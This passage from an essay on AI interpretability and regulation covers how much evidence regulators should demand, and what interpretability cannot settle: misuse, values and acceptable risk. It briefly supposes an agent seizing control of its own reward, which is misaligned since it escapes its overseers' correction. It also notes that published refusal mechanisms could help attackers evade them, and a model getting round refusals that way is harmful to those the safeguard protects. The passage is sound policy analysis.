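How much interpretability evidence to demand depends on the stakes. A regulator may need none for a homework helper. For an agent that could take control of its own reward, a warning might come too late, so the regulator would want good predictions or evidence that the dangerous mechanism is absent. Barez and colleagues would similarly let developers release models that meet well-defined practical thresholds in general, with exceptions for high-stakes uses. They argue that waiting for complete understanding would delay benefits and keep researchers from learning from real use.

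### What a perfect reading would leave open

Even if someone could read every part of a model and predict every reply, the model might still be able to find security holes in hospital software. A hospital could use that ability to close the holes, but a criminal could use it to break in, and examining the weights would not reveal who was using the model.

Interpretability can help prevent misuse, up to a point. Amodei hopes it will let developers learn what dangerous knowledge a model has and block whole classes of tricks for extracting it. A regulator could use the same information to decide who should have access to the model. But Barez and colleagues note that a published account of how a model refuses dangerous requests could help an attacker write requests that avoid the refusal. Better interpretability may therefore make some models easier to misuse, especially those whose weights anyone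 can download.

Inspectors also cannot learn from a network what it ought to do. They might discover exactly why a model declines to discuss suicide methods with a novelist, and people would still disagree about whether it should decline. Inspection cannot settle how much risk is acceptable either. If inspectors established that a model had a 1 in 466 chance of a serious flaw, a government would still have to decide whether to accept that chance on behalf of the people who would be harmed.
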